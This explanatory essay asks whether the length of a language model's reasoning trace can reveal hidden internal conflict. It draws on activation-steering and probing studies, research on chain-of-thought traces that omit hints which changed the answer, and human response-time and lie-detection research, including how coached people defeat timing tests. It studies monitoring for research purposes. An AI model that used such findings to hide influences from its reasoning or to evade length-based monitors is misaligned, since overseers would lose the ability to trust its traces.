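# Can reasoning length reveal hidden internal conflict in language model decisions?

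## What it would mean for reasoning length to reveal conflict

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their reasoning can run from a few sentences to many pages. In people, a slow response is sometimes a sign that two answers were competing, and the length of a model's reasoning is an obvious counterpart to the time a person takes. This raises the question of whether unusually long reasoning shows that something inside the model worked against the decision it gave, even when the reasoning mentions no conflict.

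In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, to play the song "Baby Shark". The only tool they gave it was a function that sets the playback volume. The model reasoned that the function could change the volume but not play anything, and told the user that it couldn't play the song. The researchers then repeated the request while adding a direction that represents calling a tool to the model's internal activations. This time the model noted that the request was about music and not volume, wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", eventually concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and called the function.

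Someone who saw only the second run would see a bad answer and some weak reasoning that leads to it. Nothing in the text would show them that the same model, left alone, declines. We can't tell from the song example whether the length of the reasoning would have revealed the change, because the paper prints extracts from the two runs and gives no length for either. But the example contains nearly everything needed to ask the question properly.

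### Tokens, traces and activations

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its answer is its trace, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in the trace. OpenAI's rough estimate for English is that 100 tokens come to about 75 words, so a 300-word trace is about 400 tokens long. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of reasoning length, which makes growth from 200 to 400 tokens count the same as growth from 2,000 to 4,000. When they run the same prompt with and without an intervention, they can also divide one length by the other to get a length ratio, which is 2 in both of those examples.

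Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers a model computes with between its input and its output. There is one list for each token at each layer, so Qwen3-4B has already computed many of them by the time it has read the request for "Baby Shark" and the description of the volume function, before it starts writing its trace.

A probe is a simple classifier that turns such a list into a prediction. Esakkiraja and colleagues collected activations from many requests, labelled each request by whether the model went on to call a tool, and fitted a logistic regression. It computes $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each activation, and $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. For the song, the probe gave a 0.16 probability of a tool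 call. An early decision is a choice that a probe can predict in this way before the trace begins. Here the early decision was not to call a tool, though 0.16 does not indicate near certainty.

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The same researchers took the average activation from requests that had led to a tool call and subtracted the average from requests that had not, $\mathbf{v} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. Adding a multiple of this vector, $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, pushes the model towards calling a tool if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. In the song run, they set $\alpha$ to 12 and kept adding the vector the whole time the model was writing.

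### What counts as conflict

The most useful definition of conflict comes from psychology. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) defines it as "the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations". Calling the volume function and declining to call it are incompatible, but they conflict in this sense only if both options are active at once. In the paper's measure, the conflict between two units that inhibit each other grows with the product of their activities, $a_1 a_2$, which is zero unless both are active. Botvinick and colleagues chose this measure partly because it meets three requirements that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had set for any measure of conflict: it should rise with the absolute strength of the competing options, rise with their number, and peak when they are equally strong.

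A language model is in conflict over a decision if, at some point between reading the prompt and answering, its activations support two or more incompatible answers at once, each strongly enough that the model would have given that answer without the others.

Berlyne's requirement that competing options be strong in absolute terms is hard to check with a probe. The probe in the song example returns one number on a scale from "no tool" to "tool". A reading of 0.5 could mean that both options are strongly active, which is conflict, or that neither is, which is not. Berlyne's own measure distinguished these cases by multiplying entropy, which is highest when the options are equally likely, by the options' average activation. This kind of probe provides only the entropy.

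There are two ways to set up a conflict in a model. One is prompt conflict, in which parts of the prompt, or the prompt and what the model has learned, favour different answers. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, give an example with two documents about vaping, one linking vape pens to popcorn lung and the other stating that vaping is harmless. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the three types of conflict usually distinguished. The context may contradict the model's memory, pieces of the context may contradict each other, or the memory may be inconsistent, so that the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. The vaping documents contradict each other, and one of them probably contradicts the model's memory as well. Inconsistent memory is not prompt conflict, because the prompt doesn't favour any answer.

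The other way is intervention conflict, in which someone changes the activations or the trace to oppose the model's early decision, as happened with the song. Anyone who reads the vaping prompt can see that its documents disagree, but the song prompt is identical in both runs. This makes intervention conflict a more interesting target for a detector, but also harder to study outside a laboratory.

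Setting up a conflict does not guarantee that the model will have one. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "objective" conflict, a contradiction among the input and the model's prior knowledge, from "effective" conflict, a contradiction that is active while the model reasons. They tested three models that reason about images on problems with built-in contradictions and found effective conflict in 78 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on the model. An automated annotator identified these conflicts from the models' written text, so it would have missed any that did not appear there. Steering might also fail to create conflict, because a strong enough push might replace the model's early decision and leave no competing option.

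Conflict is also easy to confuse with difficulty, the amount of work a correct answer takes. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes many steps, but none of them conflict with each other. In experiments, conflict and difficulty tend to occur together. *Is cognitive conflict really effortful?*, a study of how the heart responds to mental effort, points out that in the standard tests on people, the trials with conflict are objectively harder than the trials without it, so either could cause a stronger response. The study separated the two by priming people with conflict while they did tasks that were neither difficult nor conflicting. Someone reading a long reasoning trace can't separate them this way.

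Uncertainty also differs from conflict. In one problem from *U-Space* (2026), five consignees split the bill for a shipment, which consists of 320 pounds for freight, 145 for duty, and a handling fee that nobody recorded. The question is how much each consignee owes. A model can't know, but it isn't in conflict, because nothing in the problem favours one figure over another. A second problem is closer to conflict. The morning van holds 40 crates, the evening van holds 64, and "it" was three-quarters full. The answer is 30 crates if "it" means the morning van and 48 if "it" means the evening van, so a model that considers both answers is in conflict as well as uncertain.

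Contradictory evidence can make a model more certain. Han and colleagues gave six models a health question with only a misleading document, then added the correct document before it. Four of the six became more certain of their answers. When the researchers began with the correct document and added the misleading one, certainty fell. They measured certainty from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with no reasoning trace involved. Their explanation is that certainty often depends on which document comes to dominate the answer.

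Finally, an error is a wrong answer. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* describes earlier experiments in which people responded correctly despite conflict, but with less confidence. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it without any internal conflict. In the song example, the correct answer was to decline, so the same push created both the conflict and the error, and a longer trace could have come from either.

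### What "hidden" adds

Conflict is hidden when it does not appear in the trace. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it was visible. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without a separate trace, how to calculate probability, and steered it towards the subject of body positions. It started on standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. This model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of steered responses. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. Counting tokens adds little when the conflict is visible in the text like this.

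The song falls somewhere in between. Its steered trace contains an objection, that the request concerns music, but then drops it. The trace omits the early decision to decline and the push against it. A careful reader would notice the poor reasoning but have no particular reason to suspect a hidden conflict.

Reasoning traces sometimes omit something that affected the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. A companion paper by Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords in the trace and the answer separately, and found the hint in neither in 11.8 percent of 10,506 cases. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, so the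 true share could be lower. An unmentioned hint also doesn't establish a hidden conflict, since the hint may have changed the answer without anything opposing it.

Traces can also leave out the decision itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions, a probe could predict a model's final answer from its activations well before another language model could predict it from the trace alone. On hard questions the gap was much smaller.

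### The argument

The case for length as a sign of hidden conflict rests on four premises.

1. The model holds a decision state that is distinct from its trace.
2. Opposing that state lengthens the trace.
3. Other causes of length can be measured or held fixed.
4. The effect is large enough to be seen in the cases that matter.

Reasoning length can reveal a hidden conflict only if the model has a decision state separate from its written reasoning. The model may instead decide only by writing, in which case a long trace just means that the model did more work. A successful probe is some evidence of a separate decision state, but it isn't decisive, because the probe may be detecting a fact about the prompt, such as "none of these tools fits", that the model uses later to decide. Showing that the state is a decision requires changing it and checking whether the action changes.

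The claim that opposition lengthens the reasoning trace is causal, and it could be wrong. An opposing push might override the model's inclination and leave the trace the same length, or even shorten it. Or the trace might grow only because any push of that size, in any direction, makes a model write more. A fair test therefore needs to compare opposing pushes with pushes of similar size that oppose nothing.

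*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models along a direction associated with ending the reasoning. Steering towards it shortened the reasoning and steering away from it lengthened it, while mild steering changed accuracy by only about 1 percent. So a trace can grow because the model is slower to stop, even when no rival answer is competing. If a direction for calling tools overlapped with one for stopping, steering along it would change the length for reasons unrelated to conflict.

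As for size, an experimenter can run the same prompt twice and take the ratio. Someone monitoring a model in use has a single trace and must judge whether it is long for a task of its kind. Write $C$ for conflict and $L$ for a trace that is unusually long for its task. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid L)}{P(\text{not } C \mid L)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(L \mid C)}{P(L \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

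The last fraction is how many times more likely a long trace is with conflict than without it. The numerator is higher when conflict reliably lengthens traces, and accounting for other causes of length lowers the denominator. The odds that a long trace involves conflict also depend on how common conflict is. If conflict makes a long trace five times as likely and half of all decisions involve conflict, the odds are five to one in favour of conflict. If only one decision in a thousand involves conflict, they are about 200 to one against.

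If all four premises hold, a trace longer than the task can explain is evidence that something in the model opposed its decision, even if no opposition appears in the trace. The extra length would not show what the opposition was or where it came from. An operator who knew how much Qwen3-4B normally writes before answering a request like the one for "Baby Shark" could then have flagged the volume call as suspect from the trace's token count, without looking at the activations.

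## What slow decisions show about conflict in people

Psychologists can't observe conflict directly, so they have spent decades working out what they can infer from response time, the interval between a signal and a person's response to it. Comparing long reasoning traces with slow human responses is only useful if slow responses are good evidence of conflict. Psychologists can create conflict in the laboratory and measure how much it slows people down, but inferring conflict from slowness alone is much harder.

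### How evidence turns into a decision

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into three parts: taking in the stimulus, deciding, and making the movement. Researchers usually combine the first and last into a single "non-decision time". They then explain the decision time with the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It is the best-known of the sequential sampling models, in which people gradually collect noisy evidence until they have enough to answer.

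Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of flickering dots is moving right or left. Each moment of watching gives them a slightly unreliable hint, and they keep a running total $x$ of the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left". Over a short time $dt$, the total changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW.$$

The drift $v$ is the average rate at which the evidence favours "right", $dW$ is random noise, and $s$ sets the size of that noise. The person answers "right" when the total reaches $+a$ and "left" when it reaches $-a$. A careful person has a high $a$, because they wait for more evidence before answering. The total starts at $z$, which is positive for someone who leans towards "right" before seeing any dots, negative for someone who leans towards "left", and zero for someone with no leaning.

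If $z = 0$ and the dots really are moving right, the probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

Better evidence makes people faster and more accurate. More caution makes them slower and more accurate.

These two influences can cancel out in the response time. With $s = 1$ and time in arbitrary units, someone with $v = 1$ and $a = 1$ takes 0.76 units on average and is right 88 percent of the time. Someone with evidence twice as strong ($v = 2$) who also requires 50 percent more of it before answering ($a = 1.5$) takes 0.75 units on average and is right 99.8 percent of the time. Their times are almost the same, even though the first person has weak evidence and the second is being careful with strong evidence. Accuracy distinguishes them, but it can't be measured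 from a single answer. Researchers therefore fit the model to many responses at once, using both accuracy and the full distribution of times for correct and incorrect answers, as *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* explains.

If the person with $v = 1$ and $a = 1$ leans toward the wrong answer and starts at $-0.5$, halfway to it, the choice takes 0.79 units on average. If they start at $+0.5$, it takes 0.44, so a contrary leaning makes the choice take almost twice as long as a helpful one. Oddly, 0.79 is hardly more than the 0.76 that the same person takes with no leaning. Splitting the averages into correct and incorrect answers shows why.

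| Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Start $z$ | Correct answers | Mean time, all answers | Mean time, correct | Mean time, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 64% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 97% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

A person who leans the wrong way and still gets the right answer takes 0.99 units, because their total has further to go. When the same person gives in to the leaning, they take only 0.42. These quick mistakes make up 36 percent of their answers, enough to bring the average almost back to where it was. In this model, leaning the wrong way slows a decision only when the person overcomes the leaning.

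For a given level of caution, decisions are slowest when the evidence favours neither side. As the drift $v$ approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches $a^2/s^2$, which is 1 in this example. But a drift of zero, like a probe reading of 0.5, could mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any on either, and the standard model gives the same decision time for both.

### Tasks that create conflict

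Psychologists study conflict by giving people stimuli that suggest two responses at once. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes the three most common tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word, which may name another colour. In the Eriksen flanker task, they press a key according to the letter in the middle of a display and ignore the letters around it, which may call for the other key. In the Simon task, they press a left or right key according to which letter appears and ignore its position, which may be on the opposite side from the correct key.

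A trial is incongruent when the irrelevant feature suggests the wrong response and congruent when it suggests the right one. People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent trials. The slowdown is usually about 20 to 50 milliseconds in the Simon task, 40 to 100 in the flanker task and 100 or more in the spoken version of the Stroop task. A whole response takes between 400 milliseconds and a second, so these effects are small, but they become reliable when researchers average over many trials.

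According to *Conflict resolution in the Eriksen flanker task*, the irrelevant feature can automatically activate a response because people have learned to associate that feature with the response. If the task calls for a different response, both are active, but the person can give only one. This fits Botvinick and colleagues' definition of conflict, so these tasks are good evidence that conflict can slow people down.

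Botvinick and colleagues' definition was part of a larger theory called conflict monitoring. They proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, detects when incompatible responses are active together, and that this signal makes the person concentrate harder on what is relevant afterwards. The theory explains why the flanker effect shrinks straight after an incongruent trial, and why the Stroop effect shrinks when incongruent trials are common. The same amount of conflict in the stimulus therefore slows a person less when they have recently dealt with something like it. This benefit seems fairly narrow. *Effects of conflict trial proportion* notes that experiments that vary two kinds of conflict separately have mostly found that people adapt to each task without carrying the adjustment over to the other. Botvinick and colleagues also applied the theory to the way people slow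 down just after a mistake, when a response can be slow because of what happened on the previous trial.

None of this describes how conflict unfolds within a single decision. For that, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues extended the drift diffusion model in 2015. In their version, the running total on a trial is

$$x(t) = vt + A\,g(t) + s\,W(t).$$

The term $vt$ is the steady evidence from the relevant feature, such as the middle letter, and $W(t)$ is the accumulated noise. The new term $A\,g(t)$ is a temporary push from the irrelevant feature. The function $g(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, and $A$ is positive on congruent trials and negative on incongruent ones. On an incongruent flanker trial, the irrelevant letters therefore push the decision towards the wrong answer early on. If the total reaches the wrong boundary during this time, the person makes a fast mistake. Otherwise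 the push fades and the evidence from the middle letter moves the total to the correct boundary, so the person answers correctly but late.

Real responses follow this pattern. Janczyk and colleagues report that when researchers sort incongruent trials by speed, accuracy is lowest among the fastest responses and improves as responses get slower. On congruent trials, accuracy is high at all speeds. As with the contrary leaning in the table, the slow responses are mostly the ones in which the person resisted the pull of the wrong answer. Someone looking for conflict only among slow responses would miss many of the trials on which the person gave in to that pull.

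The effect of conflict on the slowest responses also depends on the task. When correct congruent and incongruent responses are each ranked from fastest to slowest and compared at each rank, the gap in response time grows towards the slow end in the flanker and Stroop tasks. In the standard Simon task, it shrinks and can even reverse among the slowest responses. Very slow Simon responses are then about as common with conflict as without it. An unusually slow response is therefore evidence of conflict in a flanker task but not in a Simon task, even though the two tasks seem similar and incongruent responses are slower on average in both.

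Ulrich and colleagues' model can reproduce both patterns by changing when the temporary push peaks. Lee and Sewell (2023), in *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks*, object to what happens after the peak. As the push fades, the total moves back towards the correct answer, as if the irrelevant letters were now supplying evidence against the response they originally favoured. In their revised model, the distracting feature's influence can weaken but never change direction. The two models differ on what the distracting feature does during a trial, which is the sort of hidden process that people hope response times will reveal. Even when the experimenter controls the conflict and the timing data are detailed, that process can be explained in more than one way.

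Difficulty also slows responses, even without conflict. In an experiment that Janczyk and colleagues describe, Servant and others varied how saturated the target's colour was in the flanker and Simon tasks. This changed overall response times by about 50 milliseconds but left the effect of conflict much the same. The researchers could separate the two influences by comparing conditions, but not from a single slow response, because a pale target adds about as much time as a conflicting one. People also differ from each other for reasons that have little to do with conflict. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* applies the Ulrich model to these differences and finds that strategy and processing speed matter more than how well people control conflict.

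### Reasoning backwards from a slow response

In all these experiments, the researchers create a conflict and then look for slowness. Inferring conflict from slowness is a reverse inference and, as with a long trace, its reliability depends on how often people are that slow without any conflict. Neuroscientists learned this from brain scans. Early work showed that conflict activates the anterior cingulate cortex, and many papers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how later work found that mental or physical effort activates the same region without conflict.

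The main dispute about response times began with a 2012 study of generosity by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In a public-goods game, each member of a group gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter then increases the pot and divides it equally. Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided quickly contributed more, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness takes deliberation.

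*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) argued that such results mostly depend on which options the experimenter offers. People choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find the options about equally good. If you offer them excellent ales and cheap bourbons, they will choose ale quickly, and you might decide that ale is the intuitive choice. If you offered the same people cheap ales and excellent bourbons, you would conclude the opposite.

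They showed this with three sets of data. In one, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. Selfish choices typically took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100, but people also chose the selfish option 64 percent of the time. Those who chose each option about equally often showed almost no difference in speed, and the more selfish someone was, the longer they took over generous choices relative to selfish ones. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one split to the other, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

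The second data set shows this even more clearly, because the researchers changed only which trials they counted. Forty-one people chose between 25 dollars now and a larger sum later. Over all 216 choices, they took 1,169 milliseconds to choose the immediate money and 1,229 to choose the delayed money, a difference small enough to be chance. Krajbich and colleagues then dropped the trials in which the delayed money should have been the better deal for a typical person. In the remaining 140 choices, the times were 1,152 and 1,257 milliseconds, a significant difference. A researcher who had run only those trials could have reported that impatience is intuitive.

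Finally, they repeated the public-goods game with 175 people and varied how much each contributed unit paid back to every member of the group. When it paid back 0.3 units, the faster half contributed 14 percent of their money and the slower half 38 percent. When it paid back 0.9 units, the faster half contributed 70 percent and the slower half 58 percent. At the original level of 0.5, the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the 2012 result. So they could make either generosity or selfishness the faster response by changing the payoffs.

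Rand himself came to a related view. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found that people took longer over intermediate decisions than over decisions at either extreme. They argued that slow responses come from decision conflict, or feeling pulled both ways, and not from reflection. In two further experiments, encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but did not change how extreme their decisions were or how conflicted they felt.

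Krajbich and colleagues' objection still applies to this result, even though it seems to support using slowness as a sign of conflict. A person who gives half their money may feel torn between two strong motives, or may have no strong feelings either way. Both would be slow if people take longer to decide between closely matched options. Evans and colleagues could not have told the two apart from response times alone, but they also asked people how conflicted they felt.

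People may also be slow for reasons unrelated to how close the options are. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people who did better on intelligence tests were faster than others on simple problems but took longer to reach correct solutions on hard ones. The researchers explain this as people trading speed for accuracy. A slow answer to one of these problems could therefore mean that the person worked on it properly. The problems took seconds to minutes, so they are a better match for written reasoning than tasks answered with a half-second key press.

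The most careful defence of response times comes from an economics paper, *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021). It deals with people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Without assumptions about that variation, those choices reveal nothing about a person's preferences. Suppose you can have 1 dollar for certain or a 1 in 20 chance of 20 dollars, and your appetite for risk changes from day to day. You might take the certain dollar 60 percent of the time and still value the gamble more on average, because you strongly prefer the gamble on the other days.

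Response times help because those strong preferences for the gamble should produce fast choices. Say that someone chooses option $x$ over option $y$ with probability $p$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of their $x$ choices and $y$ choices that they have made by time $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person values $x$ at least as much as $y$ on average if

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

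By any deadline you set, the person must have chosen $x$ at least as often as $y$. The certain dollar fails this test because the fastest choices are all for the gamble, even though the person chooses the dollar more often overall.

If you also assume that the variation in value is symmetric, you can even use response times to rank two options that nobody has compared directly. If you choose Rome over Oslo slowly and Rome over Paris quickly, Oslo must be closer in value to Rome than Paris is, so you prefer Oslo to Paris. The correct measure of speed here is a percentile of the times for choosing Rome, not the average. That percentile is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time you choose Rome. If you pick Rome over Oslo 80 percent of the time, it is the 25th percentile, and if you pick Rome over Paris 60 percent of the time, it is the 67th.

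Response times can therefore support firm conclusions, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have to assume that a larger difference in value always means a faster choice, and that anything else affecting the time is unrelated to value. They also need a distribution of times, from repeated choices or from many people. Data from a standard drift diffusion model always meet their condition, so the assumptions are reasonable for quick choices between two options. The method recovers which option the person prefers, and in some cases how their preferences for different options compare, but not whether the person was in conflict.

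### Detecting lies from response times

A lie is probably the nearest human equivalent of a hidden conflict. The liar usually has the true answer in mind but says something else, and their words may not reveal this. If holding back the truth takes time, people should take longer to lie than to answer the same question honestly.

*Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 computer-based studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. The gap was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test, in which people lie or tell the truth depending on a cue such as the colour of the question. It was only 49 milliseconds in the Concealed Information Test, in which people deny recognising details of a crime mixed in with irrelevant details. After a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, the average gap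 was 1.05 times its own standard deviation across people. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 85 percent of people are slower on average when they lie.

No study in the main analysis found lies to be significantly faster than truths, although Suchotzki and colleagues excluded one extreme result in that direction. In that experiment, people truthfully answered "yes" to about one question in ten and answered "no" to all the others, including the ones they lied about. The honest answers were slow, probably because "yes" was the unusual response. The difference in how often people gave each answer was enough to hide the extra time lying takes and make lies much faster than truths.

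Telling a guilty person from an innocent one is a different task from showing that lies are slower on average. A common measure of how well a test does this is the AUROC, the chance that the test gives a random guilty person a higher score than a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suchotzki and colleagues cite a review in which the response-time version of the Concealed Information Test has an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the version that measures sweating. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* describes a mock-crime experiment in which response times correctly identified 89 percent of the guilty participants.

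They also depend on favourable conditions. Suchotzki and colleagues included only studies with at least 20 trials of each kind, in which people could answer as soon as the question appeared and the researchers could compare each person's lies with the same person's truths. Two earlier reviews of lying in interviews found almost no difference in response time, with standardised effects of 0.02 and 0.13. Researchers in the reviewed studies often used stopwatches, asked few questions and didn't tell people to answer quickly. One long pause noticed by an interviewer is much weaker evidence than 40 computer-timed answers from the same person.

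It also isn't certain how much of the 115 milliseconds comes from conflict, though some of it probably does. In one experiment, people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller towards one of two options, and when they lied, their hands first veered further towards the true answer. This is better evidence of a competing response than the delay alone, because it shows which response was competing. But Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) found in *Telling Lies* that making up the lie takes time too. They asked people to name the colour of a square or lie about it, and lying took longer when people had two or three false colours to choose from than when they had one. Suchotzki and colleagues wanted to test whether studies with more conflict between truth and lie produced bigger delays, but they couldn't because nearly every study had that conflict built in.

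In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues looked at 21 studies and found that people consistently answered faster when telling the truth than when lying. They found no support for the popular idea that keeping people mentally busy while they answer widens this gap by leaving them less capacity for lying.

Lying can become easier when people do it often. In *When deception becomes easy*, some participants had to lie on most questions and others had to tell the truth on most. Across all participants, lies took 1,577 milliseconds and truths 1,410. How often they lied changed the size of this gap on trials without a cue, but not on trials with one. Other experiments with the Sheffield Lie Test have found larger gaps when most answers are true. This may be because people who rarely have to lie sometimes lose track of the instruction to do so and need a moment to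 recover it, in which case part of the delay comes from a lapse of attention. Doing more trials doesn't necessarily have the same effect as lying more often, since Suchotzki and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of trials in a study and the size of the gap.

When researchers told people to lie as convincingly as they could, the gap in response times was smaller but still large. In 17 studies where researchers told participants how the test works or how to beat it, the standardised gap fell much further, to 0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero. Nine of these studies used a test that may be especially easy to fake, because it puts all the truthful responses in one block and all the deceptive ones in another, so people can apply one strategy to a whole block. Even without such blocks the strategy is simple, because people can slow down when they tell the truth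 rather than learn to lie faster.

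## How closely reasoning length resembles human response time

Psychologists can draw some conclusions from response times because they know a good deal about what slows people down. If the same things make a model's reasoning longer, some of that knowledge might apply to models. The simplest test is to give people and models the same problems and see whether the ones that take people longest also produce the longest reasoning.

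### Problems that take both people and models longer

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda, Ferdinando D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times, measured to the millisecond, with the number of tokens in the traces of reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes.

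The published study covered seven kinds of problem, up from four in an early version: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, a second set of logic problems, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, you see pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

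Within each kind of problem, R1 tended to produce longer traces for items that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between average human time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC took the most. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found a similar relationship in a task much closer to everyday work.

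The 0.57 correlation is more relevant to monitoring than the 0.97, because a monitor would compare traces within one kind of task. The 0.97 also rests on only seven points, and the tasks differ so much that ARC would probably take almost any system able to do them more work than short sums. Within a task, a straight-line relationship with trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32) and leaves the rest unexplained.

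### Three objections

*PNAS*, which published the study, later printed three critical letters and a reply to each. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange, though Yueqing Hu wrote one of the letters and so is not a neutral observer.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues argued that a correlation between reasoning length and human response time doesn't show that models adjust their effort to the problem. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that lets the user choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Changing this setting made almost no difference to accuracy in five of six tasks, and the model wrote long traces even for trivial questions such as "2 + 2 = ?". Vankov and colleagues concluded that models may simply have learned to be wordy in certain ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows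 the features that make a problem complex. They regard "2 + 2" as an unusual case at the bottom of the scale, above which length still grows with complexity.

Of the three objections, this one could most weaken the case for treating reasoning length as a sign of hidden conflict. If the type of prompt alone determined the length of the trace, the "Baby Shark" traces would be equally long with and without steering, regardless of what was happening in the activations.

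Hu's letter argued that traces may be a kind of performance, text that helps the model produce its next words without faithfully representing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace can reflect how much thinking a problem takes without being faithful, much as people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning don't give a transparent view of it. This answer is good enough for detecting hidden conflict, since the words leave that conflict out anyway.

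Marin Dujmović objected that two systems, such as birds and cars, can behave alike without working alike. Both take longer to travel farther, for example, but you can't learn how a wing works by studying an engine. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity between people and models is still worth explaining. They placed it at the "rational" level, meaning it concerns how much effort a problem demands, not the steps people or models take to solve it. They also accepted that the question needs more evidence.

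That reply defends the finding but limits its use here. Conflict slows people down because responses compete. If people and models are alike only in how much effort each problem takes, we can't assume that competing responses also explain a long reasoning trace.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between trace length and human time depends on a model's effort setting. They gave six of the seven tasks, all except ARC, to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at all three settings. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but each task's correlation barely changed with the setting. Hu and Wang averaged these correlations on a transformed scale, and the means were 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting.

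The effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, high-effort traces were about as long as low-effort ones, and the differences on other tasks were modest. Hu and Wang wrote in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did.

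They suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that a model learns during training how much to write for each problem. This is a plausible reading of the token counts. It also partly agrees with Vankov and colleagues, who hold that training determines length. The two groups disagree about whether the model learns a crude habit or learns to match length closely to each problem.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence on that point. They compared pairs of problems in which one was harder in a single respect: it used subtraction instead of addition, required carrying, had three numbers instead of two, or had two-digit numbers instead of one-digit ones. The harder problem got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. The three effort settings gave nearly the same token counts for arithmetic, so these are more like 16 comparisons repeated three times, but the pattern is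 still consistent.

The results for carrying are the most informative. People took significantly longer over sums with a carry when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference in its token counts, while GPT-OSS-20B matched the human pattern less closely. The length of the larger model's traces therefore seems to depend on the calculation a sum requires. Sums with and without a carry look almost the same, so a model that wrote a set amount for anything resembling arithmetic would not show this difference.

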